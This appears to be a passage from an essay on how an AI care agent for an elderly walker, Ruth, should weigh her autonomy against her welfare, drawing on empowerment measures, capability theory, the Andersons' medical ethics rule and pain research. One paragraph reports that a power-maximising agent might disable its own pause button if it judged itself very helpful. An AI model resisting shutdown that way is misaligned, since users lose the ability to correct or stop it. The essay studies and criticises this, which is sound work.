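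The simulation assumes that every recommendation works, whereas Ruth might ignore her agent's advice, tire of it or do the opposite. Still, the simulation shows why no single suggestion would look alarming. If Ruth liked four walks equally and the agent suggested the flat one each morning because of some chance pattern in its first week of data, it would be hard to say on which morning the agent went too far.

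### Measuring power in bits

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a way to measure power without scoring anyone's well-being. Their measure, empowerment, is how far someone's actions can determine what happens next. It is measured in bits, and one bit is a free choice between two outcomes. If the agent sends Ruth's taxi to the hill or the park as she asks, she has one bit of empowerment over where she goes. If the agent sends it to the park whatever she says, she has none. If one taxi in ten goes to the place she didn't ask for, she has about 0.53 bits.

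Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to raise a person's empowerment without estimating what the person wants. By observing what follows from its own actions and the person's, the assistant learns to predict future situations both with and without knowing the person's latest action. It gets more reward when knowing that action improves the prediction, and it learns by trial and error to act in ways that increase this reward. An assistant that books a taxi to wherever Ruth asks to go would get more reward than one that always books a taxi to the park, because only with the first does her request affect where she goes.

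Heitzig and Potham (2025) take a more direct approach in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, which roughly counts the goals a person could reach. Each possible goal is an event that either happens or doesn't, such as Ruth being at the summit at noon on Saturday. The agent estimates the probability that she would succeed if she tried, allowing for her mistakes and habits and for what other people are likely to do. One person's power is then

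$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V(g)^{\zeta}$$

where *V(g)* is the probability of reaching goal *g*, and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1, which they set to 2 in their experiment. If Ruth could reach any of eight goals for certain, the sum would be 8 and her power would be 3 bits. Doubling the number of certain goals always adds one bit. Squaring the probabilities makes unreliable goals count for less. Four goals that she would reach only half the time add up to 1, the same as a single certain goal.

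Heitzig and Potham tested this in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a person and a green square. The agent did not know that the person wanted to reach the square, and it treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way so the person could get through. A designer can list every possible goal in a grid that small, but somebody would have to decide which goals to list for Ruth's agent.

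### Counting what Ruth could do

Suppose the list has ten entries. Two involve climbing the hill, either to the summit or to the bench halfway up. Five depend on her being able to walk and living in her own house, such as gardening, shopping alone and having her grandson to stay. She could do the other three anywhere, such as phoning her daughter. Suppose also, pessimistically, that a serious fall would permanently end the first seven, and that if she stopped climbing she would never be fit enough to start again.

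| What Ruth does | Goals open today | Power today (bits) | Average goals open in five years | Power in five years (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps walking the hill | 10 | 3.32 | 7.1 | 2.44 |
| Gives up the hill | 8 | 3.00 | 6.9 | 2.58 |

Ruth loses two goals immediately if she gives up the hill, while carrying on puts seven at greater risk. After five years, the average number of open goals is still slightly higher if she keeps walking, but the measure in bits is higher if she stops, because it gives less weight to goals she might not be able to reach. Continuing to walk scores higher for about six years by the average and about three years in bits.

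The result also depends on how the designer lists the goals. If the designer treated the bench as part of the walk to the summit, Ruth would start with nine goals. After five years she would have 6.5 on average if she kept walking and 6.9 if she stopped, so stopping would score higher even on the plain average.

### Capabilities and life plans

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) treats some goals as more important than others. Its model develops the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges people's situation by what they are actually able to do and be. Sen called the things a person does and is "functionings". Ruth's functionings depend on her resources, her personal characteristics and the society she lives in. In the paper's example, strong legs let a person turn a two-storey house into safe shelter. If Ruth's legs weaken, the same house will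 be less safe for her unless she has a stairlift.

Their model protects two things. The first is a minimum level of basic capabilities, such as the ten on Nussbaum's list, which include bodily health, play and control over one's environment. Nobody may leave a person with no way to live above that minimum. The second is the person's life plan, their considered idea of a good life. Nobody may take away one of the ways of living that the person's own values rank best, unless one at least as good remains.

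London and Heidari do not reduce a life to one score. They rate each way of living separately against each of the person's goals. Suppose Ruth gave these ratings out of 5:

| Way of living | Time on the hill | Staying in her home |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs every day | 5 | 2 |
| Climbs on dry days | 4 | 3 |
| Walks on the flat | 1 | 4 |
| Stays indoors | 0 | 4 |

Staying indoors is not among Ruth's best options, because walking on the flat is just as good for keeping her home and gives her a little of what she gets from the hill. Each of the other three options is better than the other two in some way, so the agent may not remove any of them, and Ruth chooses. The model also explains why some new options hardly help. A voice-controlled speaker lets a person play music without reaching for a phone, but for many people this does not advance their life plan. London and Heidari call that a weak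 benefit and reserve the word "assistance" for help that improves someone's basic capabilities or advances what they care about.

Paternalism can count as assistance in their model, though rarely. In a case adapted from the philosopher Alan Goldman, two friends are talking on a subway platform when one of them absent-mindedly boards a train going the wrong way. The other pulls them off. Four conditions justify this:

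- The rescuer knows what the friend would choose if they were thinking clearly.
- The friend is unaware of a relevant fact.
- There is no chance to tell them in time.
- The interference costs them less than the mistake would.

Ruth would be in the friend's position if rain had washed out the path, she had left her phone at home, and the agent asked a neighbour to stop her. On an ordinary day, she already knows the risk and the agent can tell her anything new, so ringing her daughter to have the walks stopped would fail the second and third conditions. London and Heidari warn designers not to treat the conditions as a reason to build paternalistic systems, because a system will often be wrong about what a person values.

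They are less clear about extreme risks. They say that society could reasonably take steps to prohibit something as dangerous as climbing steep mountains without safety gear, and that a ban meant to protect the climbers has to meet the conditions for justified paternalism. But a climber who knows the danger already knows the relevant facts, so it is hard to see how the ban could meet those conditions.

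The model also treats a person's values as fixed. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that people make many important choices while their life plans are still forming. An agent that protected only the plans Ruth had when she first climbed the hill would have missed how much the hill came to matter to her. London and Heidari can partly answer this, because the minimum they protect is meant to let people form and revise plans as well as pursue them. Ji also worries that a person can have plenty of options and still be losing the ability to choose among them. If the agent offered Ruth twenty routes every morning and always put the safest first, counting the routes would not show whether she was losing that ability.

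### Choosing to have fewer options

People often have good reasons to give up other options for the sake of one, as when they marry or promise to spend every Tuesday with a grandchild. An autopilot designed only to maximize the number of places the plane could still reach would never help the pilot land. Similarly, if Ruth decided to sell the house and move to a flat near her daughter, an agent designed to keep her options open might resist.

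Heitzig and Potham find that their agent would eventually do as Ruth asked, because otherwise she would never really have had the option of selling her house. It might first ask her to confirm, to catch a slip and give her more time to change her mind. In one simple model where the person errs 10% of the time, the agent asks twice before obeying. If Ruth erred that often and her slips were independent, the chance of her making the same mistake in her request and both confirmations would be 1 in 1,000. Two extra questions are reasonable before selling a house, but asking them before a daily walk would add up to 730 questions a year.

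Other results are more troubling. The agent would give someone the means to harm themselves only if it thought they almost certainly wouldn't use them. If it had a pause button and a self-destruct button, it would generally leave only the pause button working, and it might disable that too if it considered itself very helpful. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this behavior is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases people's power overall. In Ruth's case it clearly would be, because the more useful her agent believed it was, the more reason it would have to stop her from switching it off.

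A narrower duty avoids this. The agent could refuse to take options away from Ruth but leave her free to give them up herself. London and Heidari's two conditions work this way, because they limit what others may do to a person. The agent could still help Ruth gain options, but giving her more options in total would not justify overriding her.

### Deciding which options matter

Heitzig and Potham deliberately leave the content of each goal out of their measure. Reaching the summit counts the same as hearing a particular radio station, so an agent could take away the hill and still raise Ruth's total by giving her twenty new stations. Weighting goals by how much she values them would prevent that, but the agent would then have to learn her values, which it was supposed to avoid.

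An agent that protects Ruth's options would not have to learn as much, though, as one that acts on her preferences, which needs to know how much she values the hill compared with everything else. It can do a good deal once it knows that the hill belongs on the list, and Ruth can read and correct the list. It can also cope better with choices it doesn't understand. If it can't tell whether she skips the painkiller on purpose, it can keep the dispenser full and make sure she knows the pills are there, so that she can choose between a clear head and relief from the pain.

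### Options that do harm

An extra option can make a person worse off, even if they are free to ignore it. Course notes from Pomona College describe how Gerald Dworkin used a series of examples to challenge the assumption that it can't. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Harmful Options*, accepts that assumption for an ideal reasoner who knows the extra option is worse. But real people spend effort judging their options, may regret the ones they pass up, and sometimes give in to temptation. He imagines a computer game with an always-visible corridor that leads past every enemy to the goal. Even a player who never used it might enjoy the game less. Ruth might likewise enjoy the climb less if her agent had a car waiting every day to take her to the top.

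The experimental evidence is weaker than these examples suggest. Yudkowsky draws on the psychologist Barry Schwartz's argument that more choice can make people less happy. When Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments in 2010, they found that extra options had almost no effect on average. Some experiments showed harm and others benefit, so extra options may still do harm in particular cases.

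Heitzig and Potham's measure allows for part of the problem. Their agent expects people to choose less reliably from longer lists, so it stops adding options at about

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With ζ at 2, the limit is about 19 options when β is 3 and about 1,100 when β is 7, so it depends heavily on how often the agent thinks Ruth makes mistakes. The formula does not cover the corridor in the computer game, because the corridor spoils the player's enjoyment without making any goal harder to reach.

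Yudkowsky also asks whether it is kind to offer people a choice when you can foresee that they will choose badly. A reader of his essay asked whom people should trust to remove their choices. The agent can partly avoid both problems by treating options it hasn't offered differently from options Ruth already has. It need not introduce her to online gambling, because leaving it out takes nothing away from her, whereas hiding her walking boots would remove a choice she already has. If she asked about gambling, the agent should answer truthfully, because hiding the information would limit what she could do.

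### What the agent would do for Ruth

On this view, the agent should leave the hill open to her and look for ways to make the walk safer. If walking poles cut her yearly chance of a serious fall from 10% to 7.5%, she would have 7.7 goals open on average after five years, or 2.63 bits. On both measures, that is better than giving up the hill, so the agent should suggest the poles before it considers anything that would take the walk away.

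The agent should also warn Ruth, as plainly as it warns her about falls, that she could lose the ability to climb the hill without deciding to. If she skipped a wet month and then a cold one, she might find in spring that she could no longer manage it. Ji calls this drifting, where inertia or circumstance leads a person into a future they never really chose.

Ruth should be able to manage if the agent breaks down. Heitzig and Potham suggest making an agent assume it might fail, which would give it a reason to reduce a person's dependence on it. Ruth's agent could show her which bus goes to the foot of the hill, so she doesn't always need the agent to book a taxi, and suggest that she ask a neighbour to check on her.

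The two versions of this view conflict if the danger is greater. Suppose the hill raised her yearly chance of a serious fall to 30%. After five years she would have 4.2 goals open on average if she kept walking and 6.9 if she stopped. An agent that tried to maximise her options would have a reason to end the walks against her wishes. Under London and Heidari's conditions, it should give her the figures and let her decide, even though she would probably have fewer options at 77.

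## Weighing autonomy against welfare by a rule

Each view so far treats one thing as decisive, whether Ruth's choices, her preferences, her good or her options. On a fifth view, the agent has several duties, and which one takes priority depends on the case. The philosopher W. D. Ross defended this idea in 1930, listing seven "prima facie" duties, which bind a person unless a stronger duty overrides them. They include keeping promises, doing good and not causing harm. Anderson and Anderson (2009), in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, give the example of someone who has promised to clean their parents' gutters. A friend then rings to say that her car has broken down and that this person owes her a favour.

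Ross thought people had to settle conflicts between duties by intuition. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson object that people may have no intuition about a case, and that they tend to favour whichever duty lets them do what they want. The Andersons wanted a rule definite enough for a machine to follow, so they had a program learn one from experts' verdicts on particular cases.

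### A rule learned from four cases

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) examines a dilemma that doctors often face. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the doctor can either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The dilemma involves three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, preventing harm (nonmaleficence) and doing good (beneficence).

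Each option gets a score from −2 to +2 on each duty. On harm, −2 means the option will probably lead to severe harm that the doctor could have prevented, and +2 means it will probably prevent such harm. The scores for doing good work the same way, but measure improvements in the patient's quality of life. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the doctor believes the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if not. In *Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) explain that they left out forcing the treatment on the patient, which would have scored −2, because they would never do it.

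The harm at stake can be absent, moderate or severe, the benefit can be absent, moderate or large, and the refusal either is or isn't fully autonomous. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. The program received the experts' answers to four of them.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Harm at stake | Benefit at stake | Fully autonomous? | Experts' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Severe | Great | Yes | Accept |
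| A medicine that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | None | Some | No | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Some | Some | No | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because he is depressed and resigned to being an outcast | None | Great | No | Try again |

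The program used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for general conditions covering all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. It found that a doctor should try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would lead either to any harm or to a great loss of benefit. The rule also gave the experts' answer in the other 14 cases.

None of the 18 cases has worse consequences than the antibiotic case, so if the doctor should accept that refusal, the doctor should also accept the other eight fully autonomous refusals. Under the rule, the doctor should accept only two of the nine refusals that aren't fully autonomous, those where no harm and at most a moderate benefit are at stake.

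The rule agreed with the experts on 14 new cases, but these differ from the training cases only in the size of the same three quantities. The "right" answers for both sets also came from the same sources, a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and the team's own ethicist. The result shows that a short rule can reproduce those experts' judgements, but not whether the judgements are correct.

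### The antibiotic and the hill

Anderson and Anderson also work through a milder version of the antibiotic case, in which refusing the drug risks only minor complications. The patient understands this and refuses on religious grounds.

| Option | Autonomy | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The rule has the doctor accept, because the refusal is fully autonomous. Simply adding up the scores would give a different answer, since accepting comes to 0 and trying again comes to 1. Putting more weight on autonomy would correct that, but no set of weights fits all the experts' verdicts. Call the weights *a* for autonomy, *h* for harm and *b* for benefit, all of them positive. In the life-or-death antibiotic case, accepting is 3 points better on autonomy and 4 points worse on each of the others, so it wins only if

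$$3a > 4h + 4b.$$

For the cancer patient, trying again is 2 points worse on autonomy and 2 points better on each of the others. It wins only if 2*h* + 2*b* > 2*a*, and doubling both sides gives

$$4h + 4b > 4a.$$

Together these would make 3*a* greater than 4*a*, which is impossible. The learned rule avoids this because it never adds the scores. It treats a fully autonomous refusal as final, however bad the consequences, so the doctor weighs autonomy against welfare only when it is in doubt whether the refusal is fully autonomous.

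Ruth's painkiller is an easy case. If the agent accepts her decision to skip it, she loses some comfort, which scores −1 on benefit. If the pain does her no other harm, the agent should accept her decision even if it doubts that the decision is fully autonomous, as the doctor did with the patient who believed the rumours.

The hill is harder to score. A serious fall is severe harm, but the scale counts harm that will "likely" happen and doesn't score probability separately. Ruth is unlikely to have a serious fall within a year (10%) but likely to have one within ten years (65%), so the agent could justify a score of 0 or −2 by choosing how far ahead to look.

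The hill also differs from the 18 cases because concern about harm conflicts with concern about benefit. In the 18 cases they never conflict, since the treatment that the patient refuses never makes the patient's life worse. Giving up the hill would protect Ruth from falls but take away something she loves. Suppose letting her walk scores −2 on harm and +2 on benefit, while trying to talk her out of it scores +2 and −2. If her decision is fully autonomous, the agent should still accept it under the rule. If it isn't, the program ranks each option above the other. It ranks an option higher if it is at least 1 point better on harm and no more than 2 points worse on autonomy, which favours trying again to dissuade her. It also ranks an option higher if it is at least 3 points better on benefit, with the same limit on autonomy, which favours letting her walk.

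Anderson, Anderson and Armen expected new cases to expose such gaps and planned to refine the rule when they did. But to close this gap, an expert would first have to decide whether a risky walk is worth it to someone whose judgement is in doubt, which is the decision the rule was supposed to help with.

### When a refusal counts as fully autonomous

Under the rule, the agent never challenges a fully autonomous refusal, and it challenges every other refusal that would lead to harm. Whether it challenges a harmful refusal by Ruth therefore depends on how it judges her autonomy. Anderson, Anderson and Armen set three conditions for a fully autonomous decision. The patient must understand the situation and the likely consequences well enough. The decision must also be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from others or lack of money, and of internal constraints, such as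 pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears and values that will probably change.

Ruth meets the condition on understanding because she knows the fall figures. The internal constraints are more of a problem. She is in pain when she walks, and the pill that would relieve it makes her drowsy, so an agent that read the list strictly could doubt her decisions whether she took the pill or not. Her values may also change by the time she is 77, as most people's do over five years. The result depends on how the agent interprets "sufficiently", and the rule doesn't explain how to interpret it.

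Even a fair-minded agent would often be unsure whether a decision was fully autonomous. If it were 90% confident that Ruth passed each of the three tests, and the tests were independent, it would be only 73% confident that she passed them all. If it had to be nearly certain before calling a decision fully autonomous, it would hardly ever do so, and the protection for autonomous refusals would apply to almost nobody.

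Every patient in the 18 cases is a competent adult, so the rule lets a doctor press a patient who could pass any legal test of capacity. That gives Ruth's agent more room to press her than it would have if it simply followed her choices. The rule limits the harm by allowing only another attempt at persuasion, so a patient whom the doctor misjudges has to sit through one unwanted conversation.

### Robots that remind and report

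The Andersons built two systems on the rule. MedEthEx asks a health worker about a case, works out the scores and recommends an action, which the worker may ignore. EthEl (Ethical Eldercare System) acts on its own. It reminds a patient to take medication and, if the patient refuses, decides whether to notify an overseer such as a doctor.

Misselhorn's *Machine Ethics in Care* (2024) describes how EthEl decides. A doctor or nurse enters the time of the dose, the worst harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to appear, and similar details about the benefit. EthEl then calculates how the scores change over time. If missing a heart pill could cause severe harm after eight hours, and the harm score worsened evenly, it would reach −1 after four hours and −2 after eight. A device that always called the doctor after three refusals would call too soon about a vitamin and perhaps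 too late about the heart pill.

The Andersons later put a learned rule into Nao, a small robot that can walk up to patients, talk to them and bring them their medicine. According to UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot*, Nao used the rule to decide how often to remind people to take their medicine and when to tell a doctor or other overseer that they hadn't. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, the Andersons call the robot a prototype and say they believe it was the first to choose its actions by an ethical principle. They propose testing such systems by checking how often their choices match an ethicist's. That would show whether a robot agrees with ethicists, but not whether patients do better or feel respected.

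Replacing the doctor's second attempt with a report to an overseer changes what the rule permits. A doctor who tries again keeps the matter between herself and the patient, while a robot that notifies an overseer involves another person, who may have power over the patient, and the disclosure can't be undone. Anderson and Anderson treat trying again and notifying an overseer as equivalent. The difference may be small in a care home, where nurses hand out the pills and already know who takes them. It would be large for Ruth, because her daughter doesn't know about the walks unless someone tells her.

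Anderson and Anderson also changed the rule. In their later version for medication reminders, the system notifies the overseer whenever that would prevent harm, even if the patient has good reasons for refusing. It leaves the patient alone when only a small benefit is at stake. They illustrate this with an imagined robot in an assisted-living home. A resident who is busy talking puts off a medicine that would make him more comfortable, and the robot accepts the delay. Later, when a doctor has advised that he will soon be in much pain without it, the robot reminds him again, explains the problem, gets no answer and finds a nurse. Nobody in the story asks whether he would rather finish his conversation and put up with the pain.

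### Objections to intuition and to numbers

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, criticise the Andersons for relying on intuition. Experiments suggest that people's moral intuitions shift with irrelevant details, and Hooker and Kim argue that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable. Their evidence on ethicists is indirect, since the review they cite is about whether ethicists act on their own beliefs. They also point out that the method cannot settle cases where ethicists disagree. The Andersons would keep machines out of such cases, but a machine already at work may be unable to stay out, because doing nothing is also a choice.

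This objection still applies when only one person is affected. The rule is based on verdicts from experts who had never met Ruth, and a single verdict about a stranger's antibiotic determines how the agent treats all her autonomous refusals. That happens to work in her favour, but a different panel might have decided that a doctor should keep pressing a patient who is about to die for a belief.

Their second objection is to expressing autonomy as a number. Suppose a company gives false evidence to send a manager to prison, because this will please the press and raise the share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point, the violation of the manager's autonomy must score −10,001 to rule this out, but with one shareholder, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of the manager's autonomy should depend on how many people would profit from violating it.

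They accept that scoring works in the medication case, because only the patient stands to benefit. The objection would return if Ruth's agent also counted the peace of mind her daughter and grandson would gain if she gave up the hill, since with enough worried relatives, their combined benefit could outweigh her choice. An agent that uses scores should therefore count only the harm and benefit to Ruth.

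In Hooker and Kim's account, an agent violates someone's autonomy by interfering with their plan of action. Plans have conditions, so if you mean to cross the road when no cars are coming, someone who pulls you out of the path of a car you haven't seen hasn't interfered with your plan. Likewise, stopping Ruth at a washed-out stretch of path doesn't violate her autonomy if she meant to climb only while the path was sound.

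They conclude that notifying a supervisor does not in itself violate a patient's autonomy. The patient may dislike it, but a preference alone isn't a plan. Notification becomes a violation if it leads to the loss of privileges that the patient plans to use, unless the patient gave informed consent beforehand. This is a useful correction, because the harm in ringing Ruth's daughter depends largely on what her daughter does next. But the conclusion also depends on how someone describes the patient's plans. If Ruth has been keeping her walks quiet so that her daughter won't worry, that is a plan, and the call itself would defeat it.

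### Learning Ruth's own ranking

Misselhorn objects to the Andersons' reliance on experts for a different reason. She draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that careful and rational people can weigh the same values differently. She argues that letting experts alone decide which features of a care situation matter is a form of paternalism towards the person receiving care. Letting public opinion count as well, as the Andersons later proposed, would only add the majority's view to the experts'.

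She proposes that a care system should learn how its user ranks the values at stake, so that it becomes a "moral avatar", an extension of the user's moral character. Its designers would start with a fixed list of values drawn from the capabilities approach and interview people who need care to find out what those values mean to them in practice. The system would then take each user through scenarios, such as how often it should intervene if they haven't moved for a while, or whether it should report their medical data to a hospital. It would infer a ranking from the answers and keep adjusting it as the person used the system. Someone who cared most about health would get more interventions than someone who cared most about being left alone.

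People who delegate moral decisions to a machine might give up some of their autonomy. Misselhorn replies that the system would decide only when the user can't, and that working through the scenarios exercises the user's own moral judgement. She prefers asking people about their values to inferring them from behaviour, because collecting behavioural data might already violate their privacy. Users must be able to override the system at any time. She would offer it only to people who are physically frail but can still make basic decisions about their lives, so it wouldn't be suitable for Ruth if she began to lose her memory.

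A ranking is still too crude to settle every choice. Ruth might put health above enjoyment in every scenario and go on climbing the hill, because she thinks of the climb as part of being healthy. An agent that used her answers to discourage the climb would be misreading her values. The ranking is most useful when Ruth hasn't given an instruction and can't give one now. If her watch shows no movement for an hour in the afternoon, she may be asleep in her chair or lying on the kitchen floor, and the agent could use her answers to decide how long to wait before ringing her.

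### How one AI company handles risky choices

Companies that run general-purpose assistants have to decide how their systems should treat risky choices by people they know little about. Anthropic sets out its intentions for its AI model Claude in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document it uses in training. The document mostly favours good judgement over fixed rules, because rules can fail in situations that nobody foresaw. It favours firm rules where mistakes would have very serious consequences, where individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment.

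On choices like Ruth's, their guidance is close to what the Andersons' rule implies for an autonomous refusal. If someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude may express concern but should respect that the decision is that person's to make. They don't require the choice to be fully autonomous, though they ask Claude to take more care where the person may be vulnerable. They also want Claude to give weight to a person's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, so Claude should still care how the person is doing after the choice is made.

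Askell and colleagues list excessive warnings, moralising and condescension about people's ability to make informed decisions among the things that make Claude annoying and less useful. They also let a user who only wants to vent ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, as long as there are no signs of risk. The Andersons' rule gives no such option to a patient whose refusal isn't fully autonomous.

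When someone's life is at risk, Claude should always refer them to emergency services or give basic safety information. The business that runs the product can't turn this off, and it can't have Claude manipulate users against their own interests with false urgency or threats. So if Ruth's agent ran on Claude and its seller told it to frighten her off the hill, it should refuse. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may not always follow the document.

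A referral helps only someone who can act on it, so if Ruth were lying unconscious on the path, she would need an agent that could call for help. Misselhorn describes one such design, Christopher Cloos's Utilibot, a home robot that would monitor its user's pulse, blood pressure and other signs. If it suspected a heart attack, it would ask about symptoms such as chest pain, and if the user had a stroke, it could make an emergency call. Misselhorn criticises the design for collecting sensitive data about users and their families without considering their privacy.

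Anthropic has a separate rule for businesses that use Claude to make recommendations about someone's health. According to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* (2026), an article on the usage policy update that took effect on 12 November 2026, a qualified human must be able to review the recommendations, and the person must know that an AI was involved. Both requirements predate the update. A nurse reviewing the advice of Ruth's agent might notice that it was steering her away from the hill because it had misjudged her risk. But the nurse would then know about the hill and the pills she hasn't taken, so Ruth should know who the reviewer is and what they can see.

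### The verdict on Ruth

An agent that follows the Andersons' original rule should let Ruth walk and stop mentioning the painkiller. She understands the risk, nobody is pressing her, and she can explain why she goes. Her pain doesn't make the decision any less her own, since she chooses to walk despite it. The agent should do the same even if the hill raised her yearly chance of a serious fall to 30%, because the rule gives harm no weight against a fully autonomous choice. Anyone who thinks the agent should step in at some level of risk has to reject the experts' verdict on the life-saving antibiotic.

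The rule should decide only when the agent may speak to Ruth again. Telling someone else needs a stricter test, because a mistaken conversation costs her a few minutes, while a mistaken call to her daughter can't be taken back. It is the kind of costly error for which Askell and colleagues would prefer a firm rule to case-by-case judgement. Ruth and the agent could write the triggers down together, in advance:

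| What happens | What the agent does | Whom it tells |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth climbs the hill as usual | Nothing | Nobody |
| She skips the painkiller | Nothing | Nobody |
| She sets off in the dark on an icy path, still angry after a row | Warns her and asks her to wait | Nobody, if she answers |
| The path has washed out and she left her phone at home | Sends someone to warn her | The nearest neighbour she has named |
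| Her watch records a fall and she answers | Asks whether she wants help | Whomever she chooses |
| Her watch records a fall and she doesn't answer | Calls an ambulance | Emergency services, then the contact she has named |

In the last row, Ruth has made no decision for the agent to respect, so calling for help doesn't override her. A false alarm would cause her some embarrassment and send the ambulance crew on a wasted trip. She could reduce false alarms by choosing how long the agent waits for an answer.

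The Andersons' later rule would treat the painkiller differently. If the agent counted Ruth's pain as harm the pill would prevent, it would have to tell her doctor each time she skipped a dose, even though she has explained that she prefers the pain to the drowsiness.

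## Pain that the person chooses to bear

Ruth's knee hurts at 6 out of 10 on the hill, and she doesn't take a pill that would ease it. If her agent counted that pain in full, it would record a loss every day she went out and keep looking for ways to prevent the pain. If it ignored the pain because she accepts it, it would have no reason to suggest better boots, which she might be glad of. The agent has to count the pain because she still feels it, and also has to settle whose judgement decides how much it matters.

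### What a pain score leaves out

The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain in *Pain Terms* (2011), its list of standard definitions, as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that people associate with actual or potential tissue damage, or describe in terms of such damage. IASP adds that pain is always subjective. Ruth's report is therefore the best measure of her pain, and her agent can't use her pulse or her limp to correct her rating of 6.

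A person's pain threshold is the point at which something begins to feel painful to them. Intensity is how strong the pain is, and Ruth's 6 is a rating of intensity. Pain tolerance is the most pain that a person "is willing to accept in a given situation". Suffering, which is not on IASP's list, usually means the distress that pain causes, including worry about what the pain means and how long it will last.

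Tolerance, unlike threshold and intensity, involves a decision, and that decision depends on what the person gains by bearing the pain. Ruth's knee pain might start at the first stile and rise to 6, and she might be willing to walk on until it reached 7. In bed she might take a pill at 4, because the pain keeps her awake and she gains nothing by bearing it. She may also suffer less from a 6 on the hill than from a 6 in bed, because on the hill she knows what is causing it and can stop walking whenever she likes.

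So the agent needs to know where she is, what she is doing and why, and can't rely on a single number for her tolerance. If it recorded that she tolerates pain of 6, it might ignore a 6 that was keeping her awake. If it noticed that she takes a pill for pain of 4 in the evening, it might conclude that she must want one for pain of 6 on the hill.

### Lived and remembered pain

An agent could ask Ruth about her knee while she walks, ask her that evening, or see which walk she picks next time. The three methods can give different answers.

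In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues paid 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water. In the short trial, each student kept one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about a degree, which was still unpleasant. Half the students did the long trial first. Each reported his discomfort throughout both trials on a dial from 0 to 14. The experimenter then asked which trial he would rather repeat.

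Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, although the short one involved less pain. The choice depended on whether the ending had felt better. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points in the last 30 seconds, 17 preferred the long trial. The other 11 had noticed little or no relief, and 6 of them preferred the short one. In a repeat without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so having to report discomfort continuously doesn't explain the result.

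Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer but made little use of the fact. Kahneman and colleagues explain this by a pattern they had seen before, in which people judge a painful episode by roughly the average of its worst and final moments and mostly neglect its length. In an earlier experiment, people read discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second series only adds five more minutes of discomfort to the first. The average of the worst and final ratings is 8 for the shorter series and 6 for the longer one.

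The same pattern appears in hospitals. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) recorded pain minute by minute in 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having kidney stones broken up. Patients' later judgements of the total pain correlated with how intense it was at its worst and during the last three minutes, and they did not remember long procedures as especially bad.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested whether a less painful ending would improve patients' memory of the procedure. They randomly assigned 682 outpatients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three extra minutes, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. Patients who had the gentler ending reported average pain of 1.7 out of 10 in the final minutes, against 2.5 for the others, and afterwards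 rated the whole procedure 4.4 out of 10 for discomfort, against 4.9.

Over about five years, 53% of the patients with the gentler ending came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the rest. That difference could be chance, since it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' history, their reason for having the test and what it had found. The memory effect is small but better established. Memory was also a fair guide to how intense the pain had been. Remembered discomfort correlated at 0.56 with average pain during the procedure, but at only 0.10 with how long the procedure lasted.

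### Two walks that rank differently

Suppose Ruth can walk over the hill in two ways. In the first, she has pain at 6 for 40 minutes, then gets a lift home from the far side. In the second, she has the same 40 minutes of pain, then walks home along a level lane for 20 more minutes with the pain down to 3.

| Walk | Pain-minutes | Average of worst and final pain |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes at 6 | 240 | 6 |
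| 40 minutes at 6, then 20 at 3 | 300 | 4.5 |

The longer walk contains 60 more pain-minutes, but Ruth will probably remember it as easier and choose it again. *Duration neglect in retrospective evaluations of affective episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) gives the case for judging an episode by its total pain. Nine painful daily injections are worse than seven by the pain of two injections. Adding a painful moment to an episode should make it worse.

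Taking the lane is a mistake by that principle if it only gives Ruth more pain. Kahneman and colleagues call their students' choice a mistake for this reason. None of the students mentioned an advantage in the extra 30 seconds, and the researchers doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after the first minute. Ruth's case is different if she likes the lane or wants to loosen her knee before she sits down. The agent can find out by asking her what the last 20 minutes are for.

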